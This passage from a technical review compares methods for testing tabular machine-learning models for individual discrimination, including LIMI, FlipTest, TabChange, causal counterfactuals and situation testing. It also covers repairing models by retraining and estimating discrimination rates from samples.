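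The layer also works with an already trained generator, so a tester could insert it between LIMI's generator and the tested model. LIMI would then fit its surrogate boundary to corrected records. The original layer handles only inequalities between numbers. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended it to rules with alternatives, and this version also removed every violation. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) explains that such rules can express "if this, then that" conditions. For example, the rule that anyone under 15 has at most ten years of education can be written as "age is at least 15, or education is at most ten years".

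However, the layer moves invalid values to the nearest permitted ones, so they pile up at the edge of what the rules allow. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated records from real ones, and the classifiers still did so easily when the layer was used. Their average AUROC was 0.920 for plain CTGAN, 0.919 with the layer added during training, and 0.926 with it added afterwards.

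The more direct solution is to use a better generator. LIMI's search only requires a way to turn a vector into a record, so a tester could replace CTGAN with a newer model such as TabSyn. The tester would then have to measure again how well the surrogate boundary fits, since a flat boundary that works in one latent space may not work in another.

### Rare groups

Fairness testers often care most about small groups, which generators learn least well. In the datasets Xu and colleagues studied, one category covered more than 90% of the records in 636 of 1,048 categorical columns. If a generator never produces a rare category, the overall distribution hardly changes, so the critic is unlikely to detect the omission. GAN researchers call this mode collapse, where the generator produces only part of the variety in the data.

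CTGAN guards against mode collapse in three ways. During training, it chooses the category each record is conditioned on with probability proportional to the logarithm of that category's frequency. If 29,000 people in a dataset come from the United States and 100 from another country, ordinary sampling would pick the United States 290 times as often, while logarithmic sampling picks it only 2.2 times as often. CTGAN also penalizes the generator when a record does not match its condition, and its critic judges ten records at a time, which makes a lack of variety easier to detect. *Tabular GANs for uneven distribution* (2020) describes later methods for reducing mode collapse in GANs.

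Searching the latent space adds no information about people who barely appear in the data. If only 100 records come from a country, they cover few combinations of age, occupation and family, and the generator may repeat those combinations or produce ones taken from larger groups. ADF searches raw values instead, so it can reach any combination, including rare real ones that a GAN has never learned to produce, but it also reaches many that no person has.

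The surrogate boundary may also be inaccurate for small groups. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population supplies about 1,000 of the million vectors LIMI uses to fit the boundary, too few to influence it. If the model treats this group differently, the real boundary for the group may lie far from the surrogate. A tester concerned about one group could condition CTGAN on that group, draw another million vectors and fit a separate boundary.

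### Where the decision boundary lies

Xiao and colleagues expect records near the decision boundary to be realistic because a trained model's boundary is close to most real data. Their evidence includes *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Mickisch, Assion and colleagues trained networks to classify images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. They estimated the distance from each image to the boundary with DeepFool, a program that looks for the smallest change that switches the network's decision. For both training and test images, the average distance rose after the first pass through the training data and then shrank as training continued.

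Mickisch and colleagues point out that networks usually keep their decisions when random noise is added to an image. They conclude that the decision boundary is near in a few directions and farther away in most. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary along a carefully chosen path, even if the point where the path crosses the boundary looks like no natural image. Tables with 13 attributes have far fewer directions than images with hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the finding may not apply to them.

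Semi-supervised learning, which trains models on partly labelled data, often relies on the opposite idea, called the low-density assumption, that a good boundary passes through sparse regions between clusters of similar records. Both ideas can hold, because a boundary may avoid the clusters in directions in which real records vary and still run close to them in directions in which they hardly vary.

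If the boundary does lie in a sparse region, LIMI may produce unusual people. Real data can have gaps, but latent vectors follow a normal distribution, which has none, so the generator has to map a thin layer of vectors to each gap. In the simplified generator, the layer between 0.30 and 0.33 holds the married children of the household. Few random vectors land there, but if the surrogate boundary ran through that layer, LIMI would move every vector into it, and this rare combination would become the typical test case.

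For Adult, the evidence favours LIMI. Changing race or age flips the decision for thousands of real people, so many of them must be near the decision boundary along those attributes. LIMI's naturalness scores on Adult are also close to those of unguided CTGAN, which would be unlikely if most of LIMI's records came from gaps in the data. Incomes are hard to predict from census attributes because people with high and low incomes often have similar ones. A dataset whose classes separate cleanly could give a different result.

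The assumption also fits poorly with LIMI's own confidence filter. Xiao and colleagues justify the filter by saying that confident records tend to be more concentrated, while uncertain ones lie where the boundary twists and turns. If so, the densest data are some way from the boundary. LIMI does not need the assumption to hold in general, because the generator keeps its records realistic wherever the boundary runs through well-populated regions. A tester can check this for a particular model by comparing the records LIMI produces with real records that the model scores near the threshold.

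### Faces and later latent-space generators

Xiao and colleagues also tested a network that detects smiles, using celebrity photographs and a GAN that others had already trained to generate faces. They fitted one flat boundary between smiling and unsmiling faces, according to the tested network, and another between men and women. Since images have no column for sex, LIMI makes a pair by reflecting a vector across the second boundary:

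z′ = z − 2d·u

Here d and u are the distance and direction for the boundary between the sexes. With the numbers from the earlier example, the vector (3, 4) is 4 units from the boundary, and its reflection is (−1.8, −2.4), 4 units away on the other side.

In an hour, LIMI made about 50,000 test cases, of which about 5,000 were discriminatory. In the examples shown, the network detected a smile on the woman's face but not on the man's. However, the reflection changes the whole vector, so it may also change the mouth. If women smile more often in the photographs used to train the GAN, turning a man into a woman could add a real smile, which the network would be right to detect. People would have to compare the two mouths before calling the difference discrimination.

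Later programs refine the search, mostly for image classifiers. Maryam and colleagues used three kinds of generative model with the same genetic search, which evaluates latent vectors by the tested classifier's scores. A mutation adds random noise to a vector, and the program doubles the noise whenever the best score stops improving. It also clips each number in the vector to the range seen during the generator's training, so that the search stays in regions covered by that training. On more complex images, diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produced up to 80% more valid images that still showed the intended object.

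A variational autoencoder includes an encoder, which turns a real input into a latent vector, so the search can begin from a real example. This would also help with tables. CTGAN has no encoder, so LIMI always starts from invented people. Xu and colleagues built a variational autoencoder for tables alongside CTGAN, and with it a tester could start from an actual applicant and look for nearby faults.

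*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) presents Mimicry, a program that uses GANs that separate an image's content from its style. Mimicry mixes features of two classes and uses the classifier's probabilities to move the image towards the decision boundary. Its images came up to 25 times closer to the boundary than those of two earlier programs, and its share of valid images was up to 36% higher. Mimicry tests for ordinary misclassifications, not discrimination, but because it uses the real model's probabilities, it avoids the gap between the surrogate and real boundaries that limits LIMI.

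Yin and colleagues developed a fairness tester for tabular data that is guided by the decision boundary and also aims for natural records. According to *TabChange*, it makes the second record of each pair by just flipping the protected attribute, as LIMI does.

### When latent search is not available

A tester needs data from the right population to train a generator. An outside auditor without the model's training data could use a public dataset, but only if it has the same attributes and describes similar people. The generator then learns the public dataset's population, so any difference between that population and the right one carries over into the test cases.

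The model also has to give both decisions often enough. If it approves one applicant in 1,000, a million vectors contain about 1,000 approvals, and LIMI would have to repeat each about 50 times to reach 50,000. If the model gives everyone the same answer, there is no boundary to fit. Xiao and colleagues consider GANs for text hard to train and prone to mode collapse, and they leave extending LIMI to text for future work.

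Small datasets are the most common obstacle to this approach. German Credit has only 600 records from which to learn how 20 attributes depend on one another, and LIMI's naturalness scores there may partly reflect a generator that has memorized its training data. When a dataset is this small, testers can check every real record instead, which takes at most 1,200 queries for German Credit with sex as the protected attribute.

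## Changing the protected attribute without making an unrealistic person

The second record in a test pair can be unrealistic even when the first is realistic. LIMI, which searches a GAN's latent space, may generate a plausible man whose family relationship is "husband". To test for sex discrimination, it then changes only "male" to "female", so the second record describes a female husband. Husbands make up about 40% of the real records in Adult. If a generator reproduces that share, at least 40% of the pairs it tries when testing for sex discrimination will contain a combination of sex and relationship that almost never occurs in the data.

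The second record, the counterpart, represents the same person with another protected value. Almost every program described so far makes it with a plain flip, which changes only the protected attribute. LIMI's naturalness scores do not measure whether the counterparts are realistic, because they cover only the saved instances.

### How strongly sex is linked to other attributes

Xiao and colleagues, who developed LIMI, defend flipping only the protected attribute because the correlations between attributes are low. The average Spearman's rank correlation between attributes, which measures how consistently one rises or falls with another, was 0.09 on Adult, 0.10 on German Credit, 0.06 on Bank and 0.05 on MEPS. They conclude that the protected attributes have no significant correlation with any others.

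*TabChange*, which presents a method for making counterparts, reports a mutual information of 0.27 between sex and family relationship on Adult and treats this as a strong link. Mutual information measures how much knowing one attribute reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

It is zero if the attributes are independent. Suppose relationship had only two values, "husband" and "other". Adult has about 40% male husbands, 27% other men, 33% other women and almost no female husbands, which gives:

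0.40 × ln(0.40 / (0.40 × 0.67)) + 0.27 × ln(0.27 / (0.60 × 0.67)) + 0.33 × ln(0.33 / (0.60 × 0.33)) ≈ 0.22

The husband category alone therefore accounts for most of the 0.27. If relationship determined sex completely, the figure would be about 0.63, so knowing someone's relationship removes about 43% of the uncertainty about their sex.

The low average correlation and the high mutual information can both be correct, because an average over Adult's 78 pairs of attributes hides a few strong links. If five pairs had a correlation of 0.6 and the other 73 had 0.055, the average would still be 0.09.

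Rank correlation also depends on the order of the category codes. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women, all with code 1, and the other half are men, split evenly between codes 0 and 2. The average code is 1 for both sexes, so the correlation is zero, even though sex can be predicted perfectly from the code.

A tester should therefore check the protected attribute's strongest links to other attributes. Changing only the protected attribute is easier to defend for race on Adult, where the strongest link is 0.10, with native country, and for COMPAS, where no two attributes have a link above 0.05.

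### FlipTest: matching each woman with a similar man

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, make counterparts with optimal transport, which turns one group into another at the lowest total cost. With equal numbers of women and men, the mapping f gives each woman x a different man f(x) and minimizes:

(1/n) × Σ c(x, f(x))

Here c is the cost of pairing two people. Black and colleagues add up the absolute differences between their attributes and square the total.

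Suppose three women have 2, 5 and 9 years of experience, and three men have 4, 7 and 12. The woman with 5 years is closest to the man with 4, but pairing them would leave the woman with 2 years to match the man with 7. The squared differences would then add up to 1 + 25 + 9 = 35. Pairing everyone in order reduces the total to 4 + 4 + 9 = 17. A woman's counterpart therefore depends on her position among the women as well as on her own values.

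An exact mapping is slow to compute for large datasets, changes a lot from sample to sample and gives no counterpart for a new person. FlipTest approximates it with a GAN whose generator G receives a real woman's record instead of random numbers and returns a man's. The generator minimizes this loss:

L = (1/n) × Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) × Σ c(x, G(x))

D is the score from a second network, which learns to score generated records higher than the records of real men. The first term pushes the generated records, as a group, to resemble those of real men, and the second keeps each generated record close to the woman's record it was made from. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Black and colleagues prove that if the generator reproduces the male distribution exactly, minimizing this loss gives an optimal mapping.

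FlipTest then runs the tested model on every woman and her counterpart. The women whose decisions differ from their counterparts' form the flipset. Its positive part contains the women who receive the favourable decision when their counterparts do not, and its negative part contains those whose counterparts receive it when they do not. FlipTest also ranks the attributes by how much, and how consistently, they differ between the women in the flipset and their counterparts.

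Black and colleagues demonstrate this on an artificial hiring dataset with two attributes, work experience and hair length. The model does not receive the applicant's sex, so changing sex alone cannot change its decision. It hires men and women at similar rates, 27% and 30%. But among 10,000 women, FlipTest found 1,215 whom the model hired while rejecting their male counterparts, and 715 whom it rejected while hiring theirs.

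| Average difference from counterparts, in standard deviations | Work experience | Hair length |
|---|---|---|
| 1,215 women with the better decision | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| 715 women with the worse decision | −1.3 | +0.5 |

The model's weights are 1.2 for experience and 1.4 for hair. The women with the better decision therefore score about −0.6 × 1.2 + 1.6 × 1.4 = 1.5 higher than their counterparts, despite having less experience. The others score about 0.9 lower. The model equalizes hiring rates by using long hair as a stand-in for being a woman, which harms short-haired women.

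The approximation adds some error. With an exact one-to-one mapping, the difference in size between the two parts of the flipset would equal the difference in hires, which is 200 to 400 people after allowing for rounding, but FlipTest's difference was 500. Black and colleagues also mapped a distribution to itself, where a perfect mapping would produce no flips given enough data. In that test, each part of the flipset contained about 3% of the data, compared with 7% and 12% in the hiring example.

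For their test on real data, Black and colleagues used Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They built a deliberately biased classifier that relied on age and narcotics arrests. Of the 3,683 Black people it rated high-risk, 1,290 had white counterparts it rated low-risk. Only four of the 37,877 Black people it rated low-risk had white counterparts it rated high-risk. FlipTest ranked narcotics arrests as the main difference, which was the bias they had introduced.

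These examples mostly use numerical attributes. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) develops a version for categorical attributes, which ordinary transport handles less naturally. A tester using the Adult dataset would need a similar method, because the distance between two occupation codes has little meaning.

### TabChange: removing the attribute from a latent code

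TabChange starts from one person's record and changes other attributes only if the protected one has a strong link to any of them. If every mutual information value is at or below 0.1, it uses a plain flip. Otherwise, it trains three networks:

- an encoder, which turns the record into a latent code z
- a discriminator, which tries to predict the protected attribute from z
- a decoder, which rebuilds the record from z and a stated value of the protected attribute

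The encoder and decoder minimize the reconstruction error, which combines squared errors for numbers with cross-entropy for categories. The encoder is also trained to make the discriminator fail. Training concentrates on reconstruction for the first few rounds, then gradually gives more weight to this second goal. The discriminator's loss gives extra weight to rare groups, so the discriminator cannot succeed by always predicting the largest one.

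If training works, a husband's code still shows that he is married and lives with his spouse, but not that he is a man. The decoder then has to use the stated sex to choose between "husband" and "wife", so stating "female" produces a wife. However, a discriminator's failure to detect sex from the code does not prove that the information is gone, since a stronger discriminator might still detect it.

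*TabChange* compares the program with two alternatives. A conditional variational autoencoder encodes the record with its old protected value and decodes it with the new one. The encoding can keep traces of the old value, which leads to unnecessary changes. A conditional diffusion model adds some noise to the record and then removes it, conditioned on the new value. Too little noise leaves contradictions in the record, while too much produces a record that no longer resembles the original person.

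A counterpart is valid if it obeys rules mined from the data. The main measure is the share of test records for which a method produces a valid counterpart at least as close to the original as any other method's valid counterpart. The table covers the six cases in which TabChange trained its networks. ACS is a US census survey, NLSB includes height and weight, and Simple is an artificial dataset with strong links.

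| Dataset and attribute | Autoencoder | Diffusion | TabChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 32.8% | 4.8% | 63.9% |
| NLSB, sex | 28.6% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| Simple, sex | 32.2% | 24.7% | 44.1% |
| Simple, race | 49.5% | 26.1% | 26.8% |
| Bank, age | 11.0% | 85.3% | 3.8% |
| ACS, sex | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

TabChange came first in 8 of 11 cases, but in five of those it simply flipped the protected attribute. Its networks came first in only three of the six cases where it used them. The plain flips had an advantage because changing a single attribute keeps a record as close as possible to the original, so they succeeded whenever the result satisfied the rules.

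TabChange lost on ACS because its counterparts were too far from the originals. They satisfied the rules 99.1% of the time, but their average distance from the original was 4.52, compared with 2.34 for the autoencoder. The encoding adds 2 to the squared distance for each changed category, so if only categories changed, 4.52 would correspond to about ten of the dataset's 18 attributes and 2.34 to about three. A counterpart with ten changed attributes is realistic but hardly represents the same person.

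On Adult, when TabChange changed a person's sex, the new record was an average distance of 2.75 from the original, or nearly four changed categories by the same calculation. Changing a male husband to a female wife requires changing only two categories. TabChange took 46 minutes to train, compared with 18 for the autoencoder and less than one for the diffusion model.

The 0.1 threshold can also fail. German Credit's protected attributes have mutual information of only 0.04 with any other attribute, so TabChange used plain flips. Of the records flipped on age, 43% satisfied the rules, compared with 79% for the autoencoder. A fixed threshold is also unsuitable for small groups. Membership in a group that makes up 2% of the population can have mutual information of at most 0.098 with any other attribute, so TabChange would use a plain flip even if another attribute identified the group perfectly.

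A short rule may be enough when the dependency is obvious. In the Adult dataset, swapping "husband" and "wife" whenever sex changes removes the most common contradiction without any training. Remi, the tester from *Fairness Invariants*, adjusts dependent attributes in a similar way.

### Causal counterparts

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, base the counterpart on a causal model, a set of equations stating how the protected attribute affects the others. A model is counterfactually fair if, for a person with attributes x and protected value a, every other protected value a′ gives the same distribution of predictions:

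P(Ŷ under a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ under a′ = y | x, a)

Calculating the counterpart takes three steps. Suppose that in a causal model, salary is 50,000 for men and 40,000 for women, plus a personal component, and that a woman applying earns 43,000.

1. Abduction: infer the personal component, which is 3,000.
2. Action: change her sex to male in the equations.
3. Prediction: recalculate the salary, which gives 53,000.

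Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, while people of one race also prefer red cars but don't drive more aggressively. Let A be 1 for that race and 0 otherwise, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red be X = A + U. The table shows two pricing models for a driver with A = 1 and U = 2, so X = 3.

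| Pricing model | Actual price | After a plain flip (A = 0, X = 3) | Causal counterpart (A = 0, X = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The plain flip and the causal test give opposite results for both models. The plain flip passes the model that ignores race, even though that model overcharges this driver for a preference unrelated to accidents. It flags the model that uses race to correct for that preference.

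The causal test depends on equations that data cannot fully confirm. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and they call the untestable parts conjectures. An auditor and a bank could therefore agree on all the data but disagree about who an applicant's counterpart is.

In some cases, the choice of method makes little difference. Black and colleagues tested a classifier of law students' grades with both FlipTest and Kusner and colleagues' causal model. The flipsets contained 835 and 811 people, and all the flips were in the same direction. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) combines the two approaches by transporting one attribute at a time in causal order. It compares three methods of making counterparts for Black people, which gave average disparities between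 0.37 and 0.38 for a model that used race. For a model that did not use race, the averages were between 0.18 and 0.19, whereas changing only the race attribute would have given zero.

### What an adjusted pair mixes in

When a counterpart's other attributes are adjusted along with the protected one, any of the changed inputs could be responsible for a difference in the decision. A plain flip avoids this ambiguity because it changes only the protected attribute. An adjusted pair also falls outside the standard definition of a discriminatory instance, which requires the unprotected attributes to be equal.

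Testers sometimes cannot tell from realistic records which attribute caused a difference in a model's output. Of the four combinations of sex and spouse category, for example, only male husbands and female wives are common. If a model treats these two groups differently, the tester would need a female husband or a male wife to find out whether sex or relationship was responsible, but the model's output for such rare records may be erratic.

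Transport can also create differences that have little to do with unfairness. In Chicago, Black and colleagues compared only people whom the original list had rated high-risk. Their biased classifier rated 102 Black people low-risk but their white counterparts high-risk. The classifier relied heavily on age, and the mapping had paired some older Black people with younger white people because the white high-risk group was younger overall.

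Whether an adjusted difference counts as discrimination therefore depends on which attributes may legitimately affect the decision. In another artificial example, one group has more prior arrests than the other, and the model rates people by their arrests. FlipTest pairs people across the two groups who have similar positions within their own group, and finds 2,572 differences among 10,000 people, all in the same direction. FairTest, an earlier program that compares people with similar numbers of arrests, finds no subgroup with a stronger disparity than the population as a whole. Black and colleagues consider FairTest more suitable if arrests are a good reason for the rating, and FlipTest more suitable otherwise.

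### Real people as counterparts

Another option is to compare real people. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that changing a loan applicant's race but not their zip code may produce someone rarely or never seen in the population. It matches each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances, but does not claim that the match shows what would have happened to the applicant if they had belonged to that group.

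Situation testing compares groups of similar people instead of individuals. For a woman whom a bank has refused, it finds the k women and k men most similar to her and compares the two groups' refusal rates. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, object that a woman may have had to overcome more obstacles to reach the same salary as a man. They keep the group of similar women but choose men who resemble her causal counterpart. In their example, a woman earning 35,000 has a male counterpart earning 50,796.

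They tested both versions on 5,000 artificial applicants, using a model that considered salary and bank balance but not sex. With groups of 50, ordinary situation testing flagged 5% of women and the causal version flagged 20%. Comparing each woman directly with her causal counterpart flagged 22%.

The 5% must come from imperfect matching, because this model gives identical decisions to men and women with the same finances. The rate also rose from 3.2% with groups of 15 to 6.3% with groups of 100, as expected if larger groups include less similar people. However, a tester can use groups to estimate uncertainty. In one case, the refusal rates were 100% for women and 94% for men, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 16 points, so chance could explain it.

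In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) match people by propensity score, here the estimated probability of belonging to a group given their other attributes. On Adult, the matched men and women made up 19% of the test data, and the model gave both sexes favourable predictions at the same rate, to the nearest percentage point. Peng and colleagues conclude that matching finds the part of the data where the model is unbiased. But a husband's estimated probability of being male is close to 100%, so almost no woman can be matched with him. Matching avoids creating impossible people partly by leaving out those whose other attributes most strongly indicate their sex, and a model may discriminate through those attributes.

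### Whether sex can change while all else stays equal

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the comparison rests on a mistaken idea of what sex is. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men and 35% of women got in. Women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap disappeared within departments. A causal diagram separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through the choice of department. This separation assumes modularity, meaning one link can change while the others stay the same.

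Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to being Catholic. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, not separate effects of it. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but that does not show what Catholicism would be without it. They argue that the association between men and mathematics is likewise part of what sex means socially, and part of why sex discrimination is a special wrong, whereas rejecting people with attached earlobes would merely be irrational or mean.

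If they are right, adjusting the other attributes does not solve the problem, because a causal counterpart still treats sex as something separate that produces those attributes. Kusner and colleagues had defended this approach three years earlier, calling it counterproductive to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, some of which people can make. For example, employers can randomize the names on job applications, which changes the race that a reader perceives. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that sex is socially constructed and argue that this is a reason to let the other attributes change with it.

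The objection is strongest against the claim that a test shows what would have happened to a particular man if he had been a woman. It is weaker against a narrower reading of the plain flip, as a test of whether the model uses its input field for sex. A tester can change that field alone, and if the decision changes, the model uses the field, regardless of what sex is in society. But a model that passes this test may still disadvantage women through other inputs associated with being a woman.

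### Which pair suits which question

| Question | Suitable pair |
|---|---|
| Does the model use the protected attribute directly? | A plain flip, with a separate count for pairs whose second record breaks a rule |
| Does it treat a realistic man and a similar realistic woman differently? | TabChange, a conditional autoencoder or a written rule |
| Does it disadvantage a group through related attributes? | FlipTest, followed by a judgement on whether those attributes are legitimate |
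| Would this person have received another decision in a world where their sex or race was different? | A causal counterpart, if the people involved accept the causal model |
| Did the model treat comparable real people differently? | Situation testing or another form of matching |

A model that does not receive the protected attribute always passes a plain flip test, so only the other methods can provide evidence about its fairness. If the model does receive the attribute, a tester can start with the plain flip, which is easy to run and needs no assumptions about the population. If most of the flips that expose a difference involve impossible records, the tester can use adjusted counterparts to check whether the model also treats plausible people differently.

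When a test covers several protected attributes, the tester must also choose whether to change them separately or together. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), which extends Alvarez and Ruggieri's method, distinguishes multiple from intersectional discrimination. For a Black woman, a test for multiple discrimination changes her race and her sex separately, while a test for intersectional discrimination changes both at once. A model that penalizes only Black women can look fair when a tester compares all women with all men, so the tester should include counterparts that differ in both attributes.

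## Putting the test cases to use

A developer can use generated test cases to repair a model, an auditor may want to estimate how often the model discriminates, and a tester may only want to prove that it can discriminate. The estimate requires realistic test cases, but it is less clear how much realism matters for the other two uses.

### Repair by retraining

Developers retrain a model on labelled discriminatory instances so that the protected attribute no longer changes its output. But nobody knows the correct label for an invented person. Ma and colleagues follow ADF and EIDIG in labelling these instances by a vote among several models, in their case logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network. Four models can tie, but the bigger problem is that all four are trained on the same data as the model under repair. If those data favour men, the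 vote may label the male version of an applicant as approved and the female version as refused. Retraining on both records with those labels would reinforce the discrimination, so a developer should give both versions the same label. Votes are also less reliable for unrealistic records, because there are no real income data for combinations such as a female husband.

Zhang and colleagues added a random 5% of each program's instances and then measured the share of random records that were discriminatory. For race on the Census data, that share fell from 9.75% to 6.15% with ADF's instances and to 7.05% with Aequitas's. If they sampled from the full runs, they added about 7,000 records from ADF and 240 from Aequitas, so adding 29 times as many records lowered the rate by a further 0.9 percentage points.

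Xiao and colleagues made the amounts equal. They added instances equal to 30% of the original dataset, retrained the neural network, and averaged five repeats. These are their results for race on Adult:

| Source of added instances | Accuracy | Discriminatory among random records | Discriminatory among real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 88.16% | 7.13% | 16.31% |
| SG | 88.21% | 6.33% | 14.05% |
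| ADF | 87.66% | 6.45% | 13.56% |
| NeuronFair | 87.42% | 6.15% | 13.13% |
| ExpGA | 88.33% | 6.94% | 15.95% |
| LIMI | 87.04% | 2.51% | 8.63% |

Retraining on LIMI's instances improved fairness by far the most, but also reduced accuracy the most. For every 1,000 records, the retrained network made about 77 fewer discriminatory decisions about real people and 11 more wrong predictions. Across all datasets, the average loss of accuracy was less than one percentage point.

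Group fairness improved much less. The gap between groups in the share of favourable predictions fell from 0.09 to 0.08 for race on Adult, and by 0.02 on average across the datasets. On Bank, retraining on ExpGA's instances widened this gap from 0.23 to 0.28. A weak effect is unsurprising because flips that favour opposite groups partly cancel out in a group measure, as they did in the decision tree that Themis tested.

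The apparent success of a repair also depends on how the developer checks it. Fan and colleagues retrained a census network on instances from ExpGA and tested it on 1,000 known discriminatory instances for race, of which only 1.7% were still discriminatory. But when they ran ExpGA again, 22.5% of the new records it generated were discriminatory, down from 33.4% before the repair. Retesting known cases mostly shows that the model has learned those cases and others like them.

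*FETA* (2022) describes a similar method that retrains a network on counterexamples. On a law school dataset, one measure of violations fell from 17.53% to 5.06%, and accuracy rose. Retraining did not guarantee fair predictions for every possible input, so FETA needs a separate step at prediction time to guarantee them.

### Whether realism caused the gain

Xiao and colleagues present LIMI's results as evidence that realism matters, but some of them count against that claim. Retraining on LIMI's instances cut the discriminatory share by an average of 46% among random records but only 33% among real ones, although realistic training records should help most with real ones. On MEPS, the rate among real records fell from 11.72% to 9.74%, only slightly below the 10.14% achieved with NeuronFair's instances.

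LIMI's instances are also more spread out, because each comes from its own latent vector, while ADF makes up to 1,000 attempts around each starting point. In Zhang and colleagues' test, all 139,179 of ADF's instances for race came from 456 starting points, so even a large sample covers at most 456 neighbourhoods. LIMI's instances probably cover more of the decision boundary, which could improve the repair even if the records were unrealistic.

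Ma and colleagues provide evidence that diversity matters for retraining. They retrained networks on instances from four programs that change raw values, with and without a step that selects more varied seeds. Networks retrained with the varied seeds had 11% to 45% fewer discriminatory instances, depending on the program. The searches were the same, so realism is unlikely to explain the difference.

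*RobustFair* (2023) describes a repair that prioritizes generated records that closely resemble the training data. Individual fairness improved by an average of 9.7% without a loss of accuracy. This shows that selecting for realism is compatible with a good repair, but not that the selection caused the improvement.

A direct test would compare a realistic retraining set with an unrealistic one of the same size and diversity, with labels chosen in the same way. Real discriminatory records would be a useful further comparison, since Adult has thousands of them for race. Until someone runs such a test, the safest conclusion is that LIMI's instances repair networks better than those of the other programs tested, and that realism may be one reason.

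### Repair without generated records

Quan and colleagues repair a network without searching for test cases. They take each real training record x, create its versions with other protected values, and penalize differences between the network's outputs:

L = L_cls + λ × Σ fitness(x)

L_cls is the usual classification loss, λ is 1, and the fitness is the sum of output differences that guides GRFT's search. The penalty applies even when both versions of a person get the same decision, so training narrows the gap between their outputs before it can change a decision.

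A simpler method adds a copy of each training record with a different protected value and keeps the recorded label, so nobody has to vote on labels. The table compares both methods with retraining on instances from EIDIG. The counts are averages over five datasets.

| Repair | Instances GRFT found afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 305,820 | 80.4% |
| Retraining on EIDIG's instances | 147,134 | 79.9% |
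| Retraining on flipped copies | 7,217 | 79.1% |
| Penalty on output differences | 2,851 | 79.8% |

Both methods that start from real records worked far better than retraining on generated instances, which weakens the main reason for generating hundreds of thousands of instances. But Quan and colleagues did not retrain on LIMI's instances, so the comparison leaves out the set that worked best in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The penalty was less effective on German Credit, where GRFT still found 12,471 instances, compared with 14,773 after retraining on flipped copies. On the other four datasets combined, GRFT found 92% fewer instances with the penalty than with flipped copies.

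Both methods flip the protected attribute and leave the rest of the record unchanged, so some of the altered records describe impossible people. The networks still learned to rely less on the protected attribute. But a developer could achieve the same aim by deleting the attribute from the model's inputs. None of these repairs directly removes discrimination through related attributes.

A repair can also weaken when developers quantize the network, as they often do to run it on small devices. Quantization stores the network's weights with less precision. For age on German Credit, GRFT found 16,572 instances in a network repaired with flipped copies and 62,142 after full quantization. The count hardly changed on the Census data. Developers should therefore test the version they will deploy.

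### Why a count is not a rate

A directed search looks for records that fail, so neither the number it finds nor its success rate shows how often a model discriminates in the population. Suppose a loan model uses sex, occupation and weekly hours, with ten codes each for occupation and hours. Changing the sex flips the decision for everyone in one occupation and for nobody else. Only 2% of real applicants have that occupation, so the decision depends on sex for only 2% of real applicants.

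| How the tester chooses records | Share that are discriminatory |
|---|---|
| Real applicants at random | 2% |
| All combinations of occupation and hours, equally often | 10% |
| One step from a known instance, in either attribute | About 50% |
| One step from a known instance, in hours only | 100% |

All four figures describe the same model. A search that learns to change only hours will have a perfect success rate, although 98% of applicants are unaffected. The count is just as misleading because it depends on how finely hours are divided. With each applicant's sex held fixed, the model has ten discriminatory combinations of occupation and hours. Using 100 codes for hours instead of ten would raise the count to 100 without changing anyone's decision.

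Quan and colleagues warn that unrealistic inputs can lead testers to overestimate discrimination. Such inputs can also lead testers to underestimate it. In Xiao and colleagues' original network, changing race flipped 7.13% of decisions for random records but 16.31% for real ones. The rate was also higher among real records for age on Adult, and on the Bank, German Credit and MEPS datasets.

To estimate how often a model fails a discrimination check, a tester should draw records at random from the population of interest, such as last year's applicants, and run the check on each. If 163 of 1,000 fail, the estimate is 16.3%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. If none fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

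Small groups need larger samples than their share of the population would supply. A random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of applicants. The tester can instead draw 500 from that group and 500 from everyone else, then weight the results. If 25% of the group and 3% of the others fail, the overall rate is:

0.02 × 25% + 0.98 × 3% = 3.44%

The rate for the small group is worth reporting separately, because it has little effect on the overall rate. If real records are unavailable, the tester can sample records from a generative model without searching for discriminatory cases, but the estimate is then only as accurate as the generator.

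A developer judging a repair should use the same sample before and after the repair, and keep those records out of both rounds of training. Xiao and colleagues calculated their rates for real people from the original dataset, which includes records used to train the network, so the improvement for new applicants may differ.

### Whether an unrealistic case proves a fault

The argument for counting unrealistic records is that they can still show that a model breaks a requirement. If the model must never use sex, two records that differ only in sex should receive the same decision, whether or not the people they describe could exist. Formal verification, which tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined domain, applies this standard. A different decision for a female husband than for an otherwise identical male one would disprove fairness, unless the developer had excluded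 such records from the domain.

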